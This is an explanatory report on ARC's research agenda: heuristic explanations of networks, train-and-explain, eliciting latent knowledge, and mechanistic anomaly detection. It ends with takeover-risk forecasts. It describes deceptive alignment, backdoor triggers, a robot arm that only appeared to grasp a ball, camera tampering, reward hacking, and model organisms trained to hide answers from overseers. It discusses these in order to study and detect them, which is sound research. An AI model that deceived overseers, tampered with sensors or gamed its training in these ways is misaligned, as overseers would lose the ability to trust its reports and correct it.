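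In the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, f stands for a reliably honest model and f* for one that behaves well until it sees a sign that it is no longer in training. A deceptive model would probably meet the condition on ε, since training would have removed more frequent misbehavior. But voting is a poor defense against it, because training new models could produce deception again for the same reason it arose the first time. The signal that triggers a deceptive model's misbehavior also wouldn't be random, since it would depend on the model's reasoning about whether it was in training.

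The impossibility result may not apply to trained networks, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function. ARC still worries about it because even people who study trained networks for years understand only parts of them.

The construction also suggests a solution. A defender with the original secret key could win every time by computing the right output for the trigger and comparing it with the actual output. For a trained network, the counterpart of the key is a record of how training produced the weights, which a developer has or can keep.

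### Explaining a network while it trains

The conjecture that every network has an explanation is of no practical use if nobody can find one. ARC has a second version, which it calls "train and explain". Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so it determines everything that happens in training. ARC conjectures that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E, which receives the same seed and produces an explanation E(s), such that:

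- E takes at most a fixed multiple of the time that T takes;
- an estimator that receives the weights and the explanation does at least as well as sampling for the same computing time, on average over contexts and seeds;
- the estimator is mechanistic.

If T and E both had unlimited time, this would be the original version, in which the weights may be the worst possible and the explanation the best possible. With time limits, a company could do this by running E alongside training, with E adding to the explanation whenever an update added structure to the weights.

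If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the total computing doubles. ARC calls this an alignment tax of 100 percent and considers it small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. That may be right for the world as a whole, but the extra computing would be expensive for a company whose competitors skip the explaining. The conjecture also allows any fixed multiple, so explaining could take ten times as long as training without violating it.

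According to Winer, the explanation should include every fact that the model learns. Suppose a model learns that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer, and no human knows this. If the model's outputs lead people to use the chemical, an estimator that lacks this fact will miss the danger. Extracting all such facts from the finished weights is probably infeasible, for the same reasons that obfuscation works, but it may be feasible to record them as the model learns them. Winer thinks it is very loosely correct to describe this as training a second model that is honest by construction.

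ARC wants to watch the process that creates a network, and it also wants to describe the network by a short program that would create it. Winer sees a connection between these two goals that he can't yet explain, and they may turn out to be the same project.

### One trained layer

ARC's first serious attempt at trained weights used a network with a single, very wide hidden layer. The weights going into the hidden layer are random, and gradient descent trains only the weights coming out of it. The task is to estimate the network's average output on Gaussian inputs, whatever target it was trained to fit.

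Before a final activation function, the output is close to a polynomial in the inputs, and the polynomial's coefficients can serve as the explanation. The coefficients needed all fit within the permitted length, as long as the estimate doesn't have to be more precise than sampling with about as many runs as there are hidden units. ARC believes an algorithm can learn them while gradient descent runs, which would make this a real case of train and explain.

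The remaining step is to compute the average output from the coefficients, which involves an infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. If the layer is merely large, ARC needs a quicker way to find the terms that matter, and by late 2025 it had made "substantial partial progress" on this. It had not tried the method in practice and wasn't sure whether it would be faster or slower than sampling.

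ARC describes the setting as fairly narrow. Training only the last layer also avoids much of the difficulty, because the hidden units keep their random weights and training does not coordinate them.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

ARC has also studied very small networks that are fully trained. Zihao Chen, George Robinson, David Matolcsi and several others studied the networks in AlgZoo, the collection that ARC released in January 2026. They spent the most time on networks that process a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. These networks are recurrent, so they apply the same weights at every step.

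| Parameters | Internal units | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Complete |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling, probably complete |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Roles of five units known, no competitive estimate |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a 10-parameter network by hand that always gets this right. After reading x₁ and x₂, its two units hold max(0, x₂ − x₁) and max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the positive one shows which number is smaller. The trained network works in nearly the same way. Its output follows a different simple formula in each of six input regions, and it is always right in four of them. In the other two, it compares x₁ and x₂ after multiplying them by coefficients that should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000, so it goes wrong only when the numbers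 are almost tied. ARC could therefore calculate the error rate with a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

Checking every region works for a network this small, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases for the 32-parameter network. This was enough to roughly match sampling, and it let them build an improved version by hand that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

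The 432-parameter network is too large for this approach, so the researchers looked for units with recognizable roles. Two of the units keep track of the largest number so far.

 

At each step, A takes the value A + B, and B takes the value max(0, x − A − B), where x is the new number and A and B are the old values. For the list 3, 1, 5 this gives:

| Number read | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
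| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The sum A + B is always the largest number so far, or zero if all of them were negative. Three more units do something similar but leave out one of the numbers or subtract the newest one. Leaving a number out is useful because, if it is the maximum, the largest of the rest is the second-largest overall. ARC used this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand, with an accuracy of 99 percent.

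The other 11 units of the trained network are more densely connected, and ARC hasn't worked out what most of them do. The roles of the first five are also only approximate, and the errors grow as the analysis moves on to more complicated units. An outsider who took up the problem reported that the network gets every list right if all but the two largest numbers are set to zero. So the smaller numbers seem to cause its mistakes by interfering, but this doesn't show how often the mistakes happen.

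ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights with no more error than sampling would have for the same amount of computation. A single estimate might be right by luck, so the test averages the squared error over many versions of the network, each with random noise added to its weights. Language models can easily do the tasks that these networks learn, so a method that fails on a network with 432 parameters is unlikely to work on a language model with a trillion.

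Five months after AlgZoo came out, Winer wrote that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He presumably counts the 10-parameter network as trivial, and ARC is not certain about the 32-parameter one.

### What an explainer should spend its time on

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very skeptical of its larger plans. One of his main objections was that an explaining algorithm with a limited budget can't determine what to explain.

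Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better by most standards. But if the algorithm is rewarded for finding such explanations, it could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never learned, before it reached anything to do with deception. The algorithm therefore has to accept some facts without explaining them. But it must not accept "the model behaves well when asked to" in this way, because that is what needs explaining. Matolcsi knew of no rule that would correctly separate the facts to accept from the facts to explain.

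One reply at the time was that ordinary training faces a similar problem. Gradient descent has to produce a model that memorizes some facts and derives others from something more general, and it does so without anyone writing a rule for which is which. The counterargument was that gradient descent only has to make the model perform well. An explaining algorithm would have to prioritize deception, even where explaining it did nothing for the model's performance, while ignoring countless other details that were just as irrelevant to performance. An ARC researcher replied that this part of the critique amounted to calling the plan daunting and ambitious, and basically agreed.

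Christiano gave a different answer in 2026, after returning to ARC. The group had previously imagined a single estimator that takes an explanation and returns an estimate. It now imagines a family of estimators, G_m, where m is the computing budget. For a random network, the explanation can be empty, and the estimates improve as m grows. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, a single explanation of about a trillion numbers should make typical questions about the network as easy to answer as questions about a random one. The explanation leaves out details that follow no pattern, and the estimator works them out when m is large enough. In the earlier circuit where only ten of the 100 input bits matter, nobody has to judge whether the 49 percent is important enough to explain.

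In 2025 ARC thought it might have to accept some facts about a model's reasoning without explanation, such as a chess program's rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. That was worrying, because someone could then accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way. Christiano has also withdrawn this concession. ARC now holds that only facts about data from the outside world may be taken as given, and that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation. For instance, it should be possible to calculate, more accurately than by playing out the games, how much less often a chess program wins against a given opponent after losing its queen.

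This answers the part of Matolcsi's objection about standards. An explanation is good if it leads to accurate estimates at every compute budget, so nobody has to rank facts by importance. Christiano points out that the new position is also easier to refute, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a purely computational problem by calling something a brute fact.

The practical part of the objection remains, because an explaining algorithm still has to find all the relevant structure in about the time that training takes, and ARC has no algorithm that does this for a network in which every layer is trained. The reply also covers only typical questions. Christiano notes that a very specific question may need extra advice about as long as the question. A question about one unguessable signal is that specific, so the estimator would have to detect the danger through a broader question, such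 as the probability of catastrophe over a wide range of inputs. Nothing in the AlgZoo results yet indicates that it could. Matolcsi responded that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge Christiano's update.

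## Real-world inputs, a target to train toward, and outputs that only look good

Even with a perfect estimator and a perfect explanation, making a real chatbot safe would still require someone to describe the messages it will receive and decide what to train it toward. In his June 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer lists both tasks as necessary parts of the plan. He adds an optional part, a tool that detects when an output looks good for the wrong reasons. ARC has done far less on these three parts than on estimation.

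### Inputs that follow no formula

ARC's theorems cover input distributions with an exact description, such as coin flips and bell curves. Winer says the distribution that matters most is more like "plausible inputs for GPT-6". A developer has some examples of such inputs but no formula for the distribution. The task is to estimate the model's average behavior on that distribution with less computation and fewer examples than it would take to run the model on examples and average the results.

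Winer applies his rule against generalizing from observed behavior only to the model, not to its inputs. ARC would learn the input distribution from samples in the ordinary way, since nobody can deduce how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, and then calculate what the model does with that distribution. The model is treated differently because training has pushed its weights hard toward outputs that look good to people, and possibly toward fooling them. Nothing comparable has shaped people's need for homework help.

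Winer's simplest case has a single number x as the input. It comes from a bell curve with a known spread (say, a standard deviation of 1) and an unknown mean, and f(x) is the model's output. Given T samples, the two methods are:

- **Sampling:** run the model on all T samples and average the outputs.
- **Mechanistic:** average the samples themselves to estimate the mean, then calculate the average of f over a bell curve with that mean.

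Both squared errors shrink as 1/T, but the mechanistic one has a better constant. A standard calculation shows how much better. For large T, sampling has a squared error of Var(f)/T, while the mechanistic estimate has about ρ² × Var(f)/T, where ρ is the correlation between x and f(x). If the true mean is 0, this gives:

| Output f(x) | Sampling error × T | Mechanistic error × T | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
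| x | 1 | 1 | None |
| max(0, x) | 0.34 | 0.25 | 1.4 times |
| 1 if x is above 4, otherwise 0 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | About 1,800 times |

The improvement in the last row, a rare event, comes from knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve, so it is less useful to ARC than it looks. If the inputs instead follow a distribution with the same mean and spread but heavier tails, such as Student's t with five degrees of freedom, x exceeds 4 about 56 times as often as the bell curve predicts. More samples wouldn't correct the estimate, because the method uses them only to find the mean.

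ARC therefore needs a family of distributions broad enough to include the real one. Winer mentions one candidate, a bell curve passed through a diffusion model (the kind of network that generates images) with random weights. Finding a family that describes people's messages well, including the very rare ones, would be much harder than finding the mean of a bell curve.

Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants examples in the data to mislead whoever learns from it. It would then no longer be safe to learn the input distribution from samples alone. He mentions this exception in a footnote, but it may deserve more attention, because some users write messages specifically to make a model break its rules, and other AI models write some of the text that a deployed model reads.

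ARC had spent very little time on any of this by June 2026. Winer reports that over the previous few months, a problem nobody knew how to approach had become a series of well-defined technical questions. ARC hands other estimation problems to outside academics, but these questions still required too much background for that.

### Something to train toward

The last step of the plan is to train the model against an estimate, so ARC has to choose what to estimate. Winer wants a mathematically well-defined function that scores how good the model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, are. The function can be slow and impractical to run. The catastrophe detector is a very limited version of such a function, since a model that refused every request would presumably never trigger it.

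No short list of rules has ever captured morality well, so current proposals rely on somebody's judgment. One is corrigibility. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down, and Winer describes this as deferring to the user's future self. The other is indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, in which the AI acts on its own best guess about what an idealized version of the user would want. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* writes this as a function that scores a possible world w:

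U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealized process of reflection.

Suppose someone tells an AI to sell the family house, and the AI predicts that they would decide against it after long reflection. A corrigible AI might warn them but would let them decide, while an AI that maximized U might refuse to sell.

Christiano has worked on this since at least 2012, when *A formalization of indirect normativity* gave what he believed was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution. One difficulty is that working out what a precise definition recommends can require a longer calculation than an AI could carry out.

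ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge has a more modest version, which the online discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK* quotes at length. Today's user judges only what happens to them over the next 24 hours and chooses who should judge after that, by default the same person a little later. Each judge then chooses the next. If each is somewhat wiser than the last, the chain eventually reaches someone who can evaluate a distant future that today's user wouldn't understand. A participant in the discussion worried about people who truly want to hurt others to get ahead. A chain that starts from what people want now might lock in desires they would rather not have.

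Winer's preferred version is also local. The AI helps the user stay safe and learn about the real world, according to the user's current preferences. It leaves hard questions that the user can't yet answer to the user's future self. Winer finds this more plausible than having the AI imagine a committee of the thousand greatest minds.

However, the AI can influence the user's future self, who will judge it. Suppose an AI manages someone's savings and loses half of them. It could try to earn the money back or persuade the owner that the year had gone well. If its score is the owner's satisfaction in December, either approach might work. Winer says the plan needs "decoupled feedback", which means judgments that the AI's action can't sway. He considers the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good a real technical problem. An AI that teaches the user something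 true also changes the user's later judgments, so a rule against all influence would forbid the learning that Winer wants the AI to support.

Winer suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train a model to be corrigible or to follow indirect normativity. But ARC hasn't worked out how, and it won't be able to test the techniques for years. He calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. To work on it productively, someone needs to understand ARC's methods well and have decent knowledge of the rest of alignment research, and he thinks few people have both. He hopes to start working on it seriously.

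### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI can also mislead people through their instruments. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's work, Neyman describes a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, 2021) describes a more dangerous version of the bank-camera problem. A planning program uses the model's predictions to pick the sequence of actions with the best-looking footage. Some sequences involve tampering with the cameras, so developers need to train the model to report tampering that the footage won't show.

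The obvious method is to ask the model questions and reward correct answers. A model could learn to answer from its internal information, or to give the answer it predicts the human evaluator will reach from the footage. As long as the evaluator is always right during training, both kinds of model get a perfect score. Their answers differ only when the evaluator is wrong, for instance because the cameras have been hacked.

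In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two results. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every model that gets the best possible score imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator is perfect during training but would make mistakes elsewhere, a training method with no preference among the best-scoring models may still produce one that imitates the evaluator. In the second case, training could also produce an honest model by luck. Neither result applies to methods that choose between models by looking at their internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as one possible source of feedback.

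ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from late 2022, proposes looking at a model's internals without asking the model anything. Suppose a diamond sits in a vault and a model predicts what the vault's cameras will show.

1. Collect many cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation of why the model predicts footage of a diamond in those cases. For a model with detailed physics, it might be that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that stays put.
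3. For a new plan of action, check whether the same explanation accounts for the predicted footage.

If a thief plays a recording to the cameras, the footage looks the same but no longer depends on light from the vault, so the explanation fails. It also fails if the thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy. The atoms normally stay put because nothing disturbs them much, but here the thief has replaced them all with matching ones.

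### Finding gliders

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through the idea in a much simpler setting, the Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and a fixed rule updates every cell according to its neighbors. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

Some hypothetical scientists can't see the grid, but they have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its own cell is alive, which happens on 0.1 percent of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 percent of steps, but this happens on 0.01 percent, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that some object travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing what it looks like.

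They train a model to reproduce the readings. ARC supposes that the model fills a grid at random, with 10 percent of cells alive, and then applies the rules of the game. A very crude heuristic argument treats all cells as independent at every step. The estimated share of live cells falls from 10 percent to 5 percent and then to about 0.75 percent, but this argument doesn't connect A to B.

A better argument also considers one way a glider could produce the pattern. The random grid has a glider at the right place with a probability of about 0.004 percent. If nothing gets in its way, the glider passes through A and reaches B 100 steps later. This raises the estimated rate of the pattern to about 0.004 percent, which is 40 times what independence predicts but still less than half the observed rate.

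This argument can also be used to detect gliders. The next time B fires 100 steps after A, a program checks whether the five cells appeared in the model's grid and whether their path was clear. If both are true, a glider caused the pattern. Nobody has to read the argument and recognize the glider, which matters for a network with a trillion weights.

A fuller explanation would include other causes, such as ARC's example of the acorn, a small pattern that expands and might set off both sensors. Suppose that gliders account for 99.99 percent of the correlation between A and B, that acorns account for the rest, and that nobody has labeled either. The program looks for any part of the explanation that accounts for at least 99.9 percent of the correlation in the training data but doesn't cover the new case. It flags an acorn because the explanation still accounts for 99.99 percent of the correlation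 without the part about acorns. It doesn't flag an ordinary glider, since an explanation without gliders would account for almost none of the correlation.

A careless version of this search would flag every new grid, because any grid has some rare feature, such as a particular combination of live cells. The program could split the glider argument into one part for grids with that feature and another for grids without it. The second part would cover nearly all the training data but not the new grid. ARC hopes to prevent this by letting the program choose only among the pieces of a single explanation that doesn't involve the feature.

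### New reasons that are harmless

Even without that mistake, the method has trouble with anything new. A glider gun is a larger pattern that emits gliders. If the training data contains no guns, the program will probably flag a gun's gliders, because they didn't come from the starting grid in the usual way. Similarly, if nobody tried to rob the vault during training, the detector might flag a new defense that stops a thief as readily as it would flag tampering, because the diamond stays on camera for a new reason.

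ARC proposes to solve this by using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and finding the latest event that causes both readings. If no thief comes, or if the AI stops one, both readings are normal because the diamond is safe. If a thief fakes both readings, their common cause is the thief's tampering. ARC wrote in the glider exercise that it wasn't sure this would work.

Another idea is to remove half the actions from the AI's plan, since half-finished tampering tends to show. If the plan was to fake the footage, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. If the plan was to defend the diamond honestly, the thief may get it, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. This test can go wrong when the thief is the one tampering, because half of an honest defense might protect only half of the cameras and make an honest AI look guilty.

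ARC also hoped that mechanistic anomaly detection would expose deceptive alignment. During training, a deceptive model's answers vary with what it has computed about the world, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. After release, that decision could change, giving its outputs a new reason that the method could detect. But the model's behavior in both situations could also be explained by saying that it does whatever serves its long-term aim, and under that explanation a betrayal would not look abnormal. A more detailed explanation would distinguish the two situations, but it would also make harmless new behavior look abnormal more often. *MAD Agenda*, an outside researcher's notes on the problem, points out that a great many inputs after release will differ somewhat from those in training, so a method that flags a large share of them is unacceptable.

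In late 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) spent about a third of its research effort on using explanations to detect anomalies. By June 2026 it had mostly set the work aside. Winer wrote in his overview for ARC that success would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. But he wrote that nobody had stated this hope as a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He couldn't begin to explain how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either, though many of his colleagues remained optimistic.

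### Tests on real networks

Other researchers have built detectors that don't depend on a conjecture. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The detectors learned what the models' internal numbers looked like on easy questions with Alice-type names. They then had to identify the Bob-type cases among harder questions with unfamiliar names.

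The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random abnormal case as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. One of the better methods averaged 0.94 on Mistral's model but 0.79 on Meta's. On the Meta model's non-arithmetic tasks, every average score was below 0.8 and many were close to 0.5. No detector worked for every model and task. Most tasks were easier in an earlier version with only two names, probably because the detectors could recognize the name.

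*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies a more basic difficulty. To flag an abnormal mechanism, researchers need to be confident about what counts as a single mechanism, but current tools pick out a network's active features rather than mechanisms.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid dividing up the network at all. They change all the weights slightly, many times over, and record how the model's loss on each input rises and falls. If two inputs depend on the same internal mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. An input is suspicious if its loss doesn't move with those of a set of trusted examples. They tested this on language models with backdoors, and these are the scores on the same scale for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google:

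| What triggers the backdoor | Four detectors that use internal numbers | New method |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.45 to 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A trigger in a model trained to evade such detectors | 0.37 to 0.91 | 1.00 |

The method also did well on image models when 5 percent of the training data was poisoned, scoring 0.93 on a measure where doing nothing scores 0.5. The next best defense scored 0.83. When only 0.1 percent was poisoned, the method scored 0.63, barely ahead of the best alternative at 0.59.

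These are strong results, but backdoors may be an easy case. Keenan and colleagues argue that their method works because a backdoor must leave normal behavior unchanged, so it mostly depends on changes to the weights that normal behavior doesn't use. A deceptive model might use the same planning for its good answers and its deceptive ones, in which case the losses could rise and fall together. The method also needs examples for which people trust the mechanism as well as the output, and it takes more computation than competing methods. It isn't mechanistic by Winer's rule, because it assumes that correlations measured on sampled changes to the weights hold in general.

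In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, de Montjoye and Bethge (2026) argue that existing test models fall short. They trained new ones to look for security flaws in code, and to withhold an answer when the overseer seems not to know it but give it otherwise. The researchers also trained the models to keep finding flaws while resisting attempts to extract the answers. Their strongest model resists extraction much better than earlier ones. It also matches the tampered camera case more closely than a model with a trigger phrase does, because it hides only what the overseer can't check.

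## Whether the work can be ready in time, and who else has joined it

Winer thinks ARC is years away from being able to test its ideas for training a model toward good behavior. Christiano, who runs ARC, thinks there may be much less time than that. In November he estimated a one-in-three chance that AI systems able to overthrow a government would exist within a year, unless developers slow down, according to the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

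### Christiano's forecasts

Christiano expects the danger to come from automated AI research. Once AI systems can do all the work of improving AI, each improvement adds more and better AI researchers, which then make further improvements. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), written in September, says that six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer. Christiano was very unsure when full automation would arrive, and thought it could take from several months to several years. He expected that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence if developers built it this way without much better alignment methods.

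In September Christiano put the risk of losing control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. By mid-November he put the risk for the next year closer to 10 percent, and well above that if developers pressed ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano's view changed partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Christiano had described the September numbers as subjective beliefs with no precise model behind them, and the same caution applies to the November ones.

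The headline refers to the seat Christiano took in September on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, where he serves on the Safety and Security Committee. He wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behavior they can verify. In the interview, speaking as a private citizen, he went further than any AI company has and said developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. Otherwise, a company that slowed down for safety might lose its methods to a rival that didn't. The seat gives him some influence over these decisions, and it also means that ARC's director helps oversee a company whose models ARC hopes to check.

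Patel summarizes his view on alignment: better grading of models' work, and fixes for the tricks models use to get high scores, should help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves while they are rapidly improving. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

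### The case for a long bet

Christiano's argument for working on the theory of random networks with so little time left starts from a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Those methods include studying how training shapes a model's behavior, building systems to monitor and restrain models, and looking for signs of misalignment. They could easily fail together. Perhaps every way of training a very capable model teaches it to game the training. Monitoring fails once people can't recognize a malicious action even when another AI points it out, and detecting a problem doesn't show how to fix it.

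Developers could then slow down, but Christiano thinks this would probably add only months or years. Even after dramatic evidence of danger, he thinks the delay probably wouldn't last four years. People would spend much of that time on emergencies. AI systems would speed up a lot of work, but their conceptual research might still be what he calls "slop", written to look good in the short term. He therefore wants to do as much of the thinking as possible beforehand. He also doubts that researchers would learn much from watching today's methods fail, because a model that hacks a website to raise its score and one that tries to seize a government could be doing the same thing at different scales.

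ARC is making two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have usually explained them by hand too. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated patterns, and ARC hopes that gradient descent can also find the explanations. Christiano puts the chance of this below 50%.

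His estimate of a 10 percent chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals already accounts for the possibility that superhuman AI arrives first. He thinks ARC's next few years of work might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent. That is a small reduction, but he believes few projects of ARC's size can reduce the risk as much.

The schedule is still very tight. Christiano thinks it could take 6 to 12 months just to find out that the program has failed, which might use up the whole year covered by his one-in-three forecast. A pause to improve security would last about as long, so it might give ARC time to find out whether its approach works, but probably not to finish the work.

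ARC is hiring to speed up its work. Besides the engineer who would automate its research, Christiano wants a chief of staff to take over most of its management. He plans another round of hiring for researchers within a few months.

### What AI can do for the mathematics

ARC's program consists largely of mathematical problems, which AI has become extremely good at solving. OpenAI started training a new internal model on August 28, 2026. By September 21, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems.

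Some of ARC's problems are ready to give to an AI model, such as extending the theorem about wide random networks from polynomials to ReLU, or finding an estimator that matches sampling on permanents of matrices of 0s and 1s. ARC already gives problems like these to academics, who can work on them without first learning the whole research program. AI can settle such problems too, as an internal OpenAI model did when it disproved ARC's conjecture about cumulative error.

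Other parts of the program have no exact statement yet. Nobody has defined "mechanistic", chosen a form for explanations of trained networks, or turned the hope for anomaly detection into a conjecture. A proof checker such as Lean can check a proof from an untrusted AI because the statement is fixed in advance, but it can't check whether a definition captures what ARC means. If a model proposed a definition of "mechanistic" that missed some kinds of deception, researchers would have to notice the gap themselves.

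AI could still help by finding flaws in definitions, such as the flaws in ARC's first versions of the matching sampling principle and the circuit conjecture. A model that found such flaws in minutes could save ARC months, but someone would still have to think of a better version and decide whether it was worth proving.

For the small networks in AlgZoo, a model could try thousands of estimation methods and compare their scores. But this might only produce cleverer sampling, as it did in the first phase of the White-Box Estimation Challenge. To get explanations, ARC would have to say exactly which methods don't count, and that requires the definition it still lacks.

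Whether AI mathematics improves ARC's chances overall depends on what else AI speeds up. The results that might help ARC are also part of why Christiano expects superintelligence sooner. If AI makes AI research ten times faster but only doubles the speed at which ARC settles its definitions, ARC falls further behind.

### Tsimerman's institute

Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman made the change because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and was very worried that AI could kill everyone. Nichols (2026) reports in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* that Tsimerman took leave from the University of Toronto to work at OpenAI because he thinks the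 best place to work on safety is inside an AI lab.

In September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which he co-founded and where he is scientific director. According to Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, the institute has an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who build the most advanced models. It aims to develop methods to quantify the risks of AI.

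Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* quotes Tsimerman on why this work might suit mathematicians. He says nobody yet has the right ideas for a safe superintelligence, and mathematicians are comfortable working on problems whose answers they don't know. He wants to find out how to tell from the "pile of numbers" inside a network what it has learned and how it makes decisions. ARC is working on much the same question, but the institute hasn't committed to one conjecture about the answer. The institute will run seminars and working groups like a university department, and will publish lecture notes and blog posts when peer review would slow it down. Tsimerman says he would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem before the institute opened.

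Its first full research semester begins in January 2027, so it has no results to judge. Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance that superintelligence will arrive before the first year is over. Tsimerman argued in Time that mathematics is critical to understanding a technology rigorously. That is a reason to recruit mathematicians, but it doesn't show that they can develop a rigorous theory of trained networks.

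Timothy Gowers, whose essay on mathematical coincidences inspired ARC's conjecture about circuits, has joined the institute's scientific advisory panel. He writes that he isn't an expert and wasn't as concerned as Tsimerman, and that until recently he worried more about climate change. He joined because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and, with so much at stake, wanted more people to think about it.

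Gowers also calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be 0.001 times the world's population, or more than eight million. The multiplication is right, but the 0.1 is a supposition. Nobody can measure how much a semester of seminars changes the probability of extinction, and Gowers could just as easily have supposed 0.0001. Tsimerman says that an international treaty to slow down AI would probably do far more, especially in the short term.

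Other mathematicians and computer scientists have picked narrower problems. Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* describes Santosh Vempala's work with OpenAI on why language models hallucinate, or state false things as if they were true. Vempala is also working on reward hacking and on systems that improve themselves.

### A formula for when a chatbot turns bad

In October 2026 two physicists at George Washington University, Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, published a formula for predicting when a chatbot will switch from good output to bad. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* reports that it appeared in the journal Patterns. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) had derived the first version for a single attention head, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each earlier word gets. *Competition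 for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) extended it to whole models.

The formula represents each piece of text as a list of numbers taken from the model's second-to-last layer. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the lists for the conversation so far. Let g be the average list for six examples of good output, and b the average for six examples of bad output. For a question about the shape of the Earth, g might come from phrases meaning "round" and b from phrases meaning "flat". The dot product p·g, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, measures how strongly p aligns with good output.

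At each step, the attention head forms a weighted average of the conversation. The next output is good if this average has a larger dot product with g than with b. The number of good outputs before the first bad one is then

n* = [sum over i of (pᵢ·g − pᵢ·b) × e^(pᵢ·g/T)] / [(g·b − g·g) × e^(g·g/T)],

rounded up to a whole number, with negative values counted as 0. T is a constant that depends on the model's design. The formula applies when g·b is larger than g·g, which means that good output pulls the average toward bad output. The conversation may favor good output at first, but each good sentence weakens that preference until the output tips. If g·b is smaller than g·g, good output can continue indefinitely.

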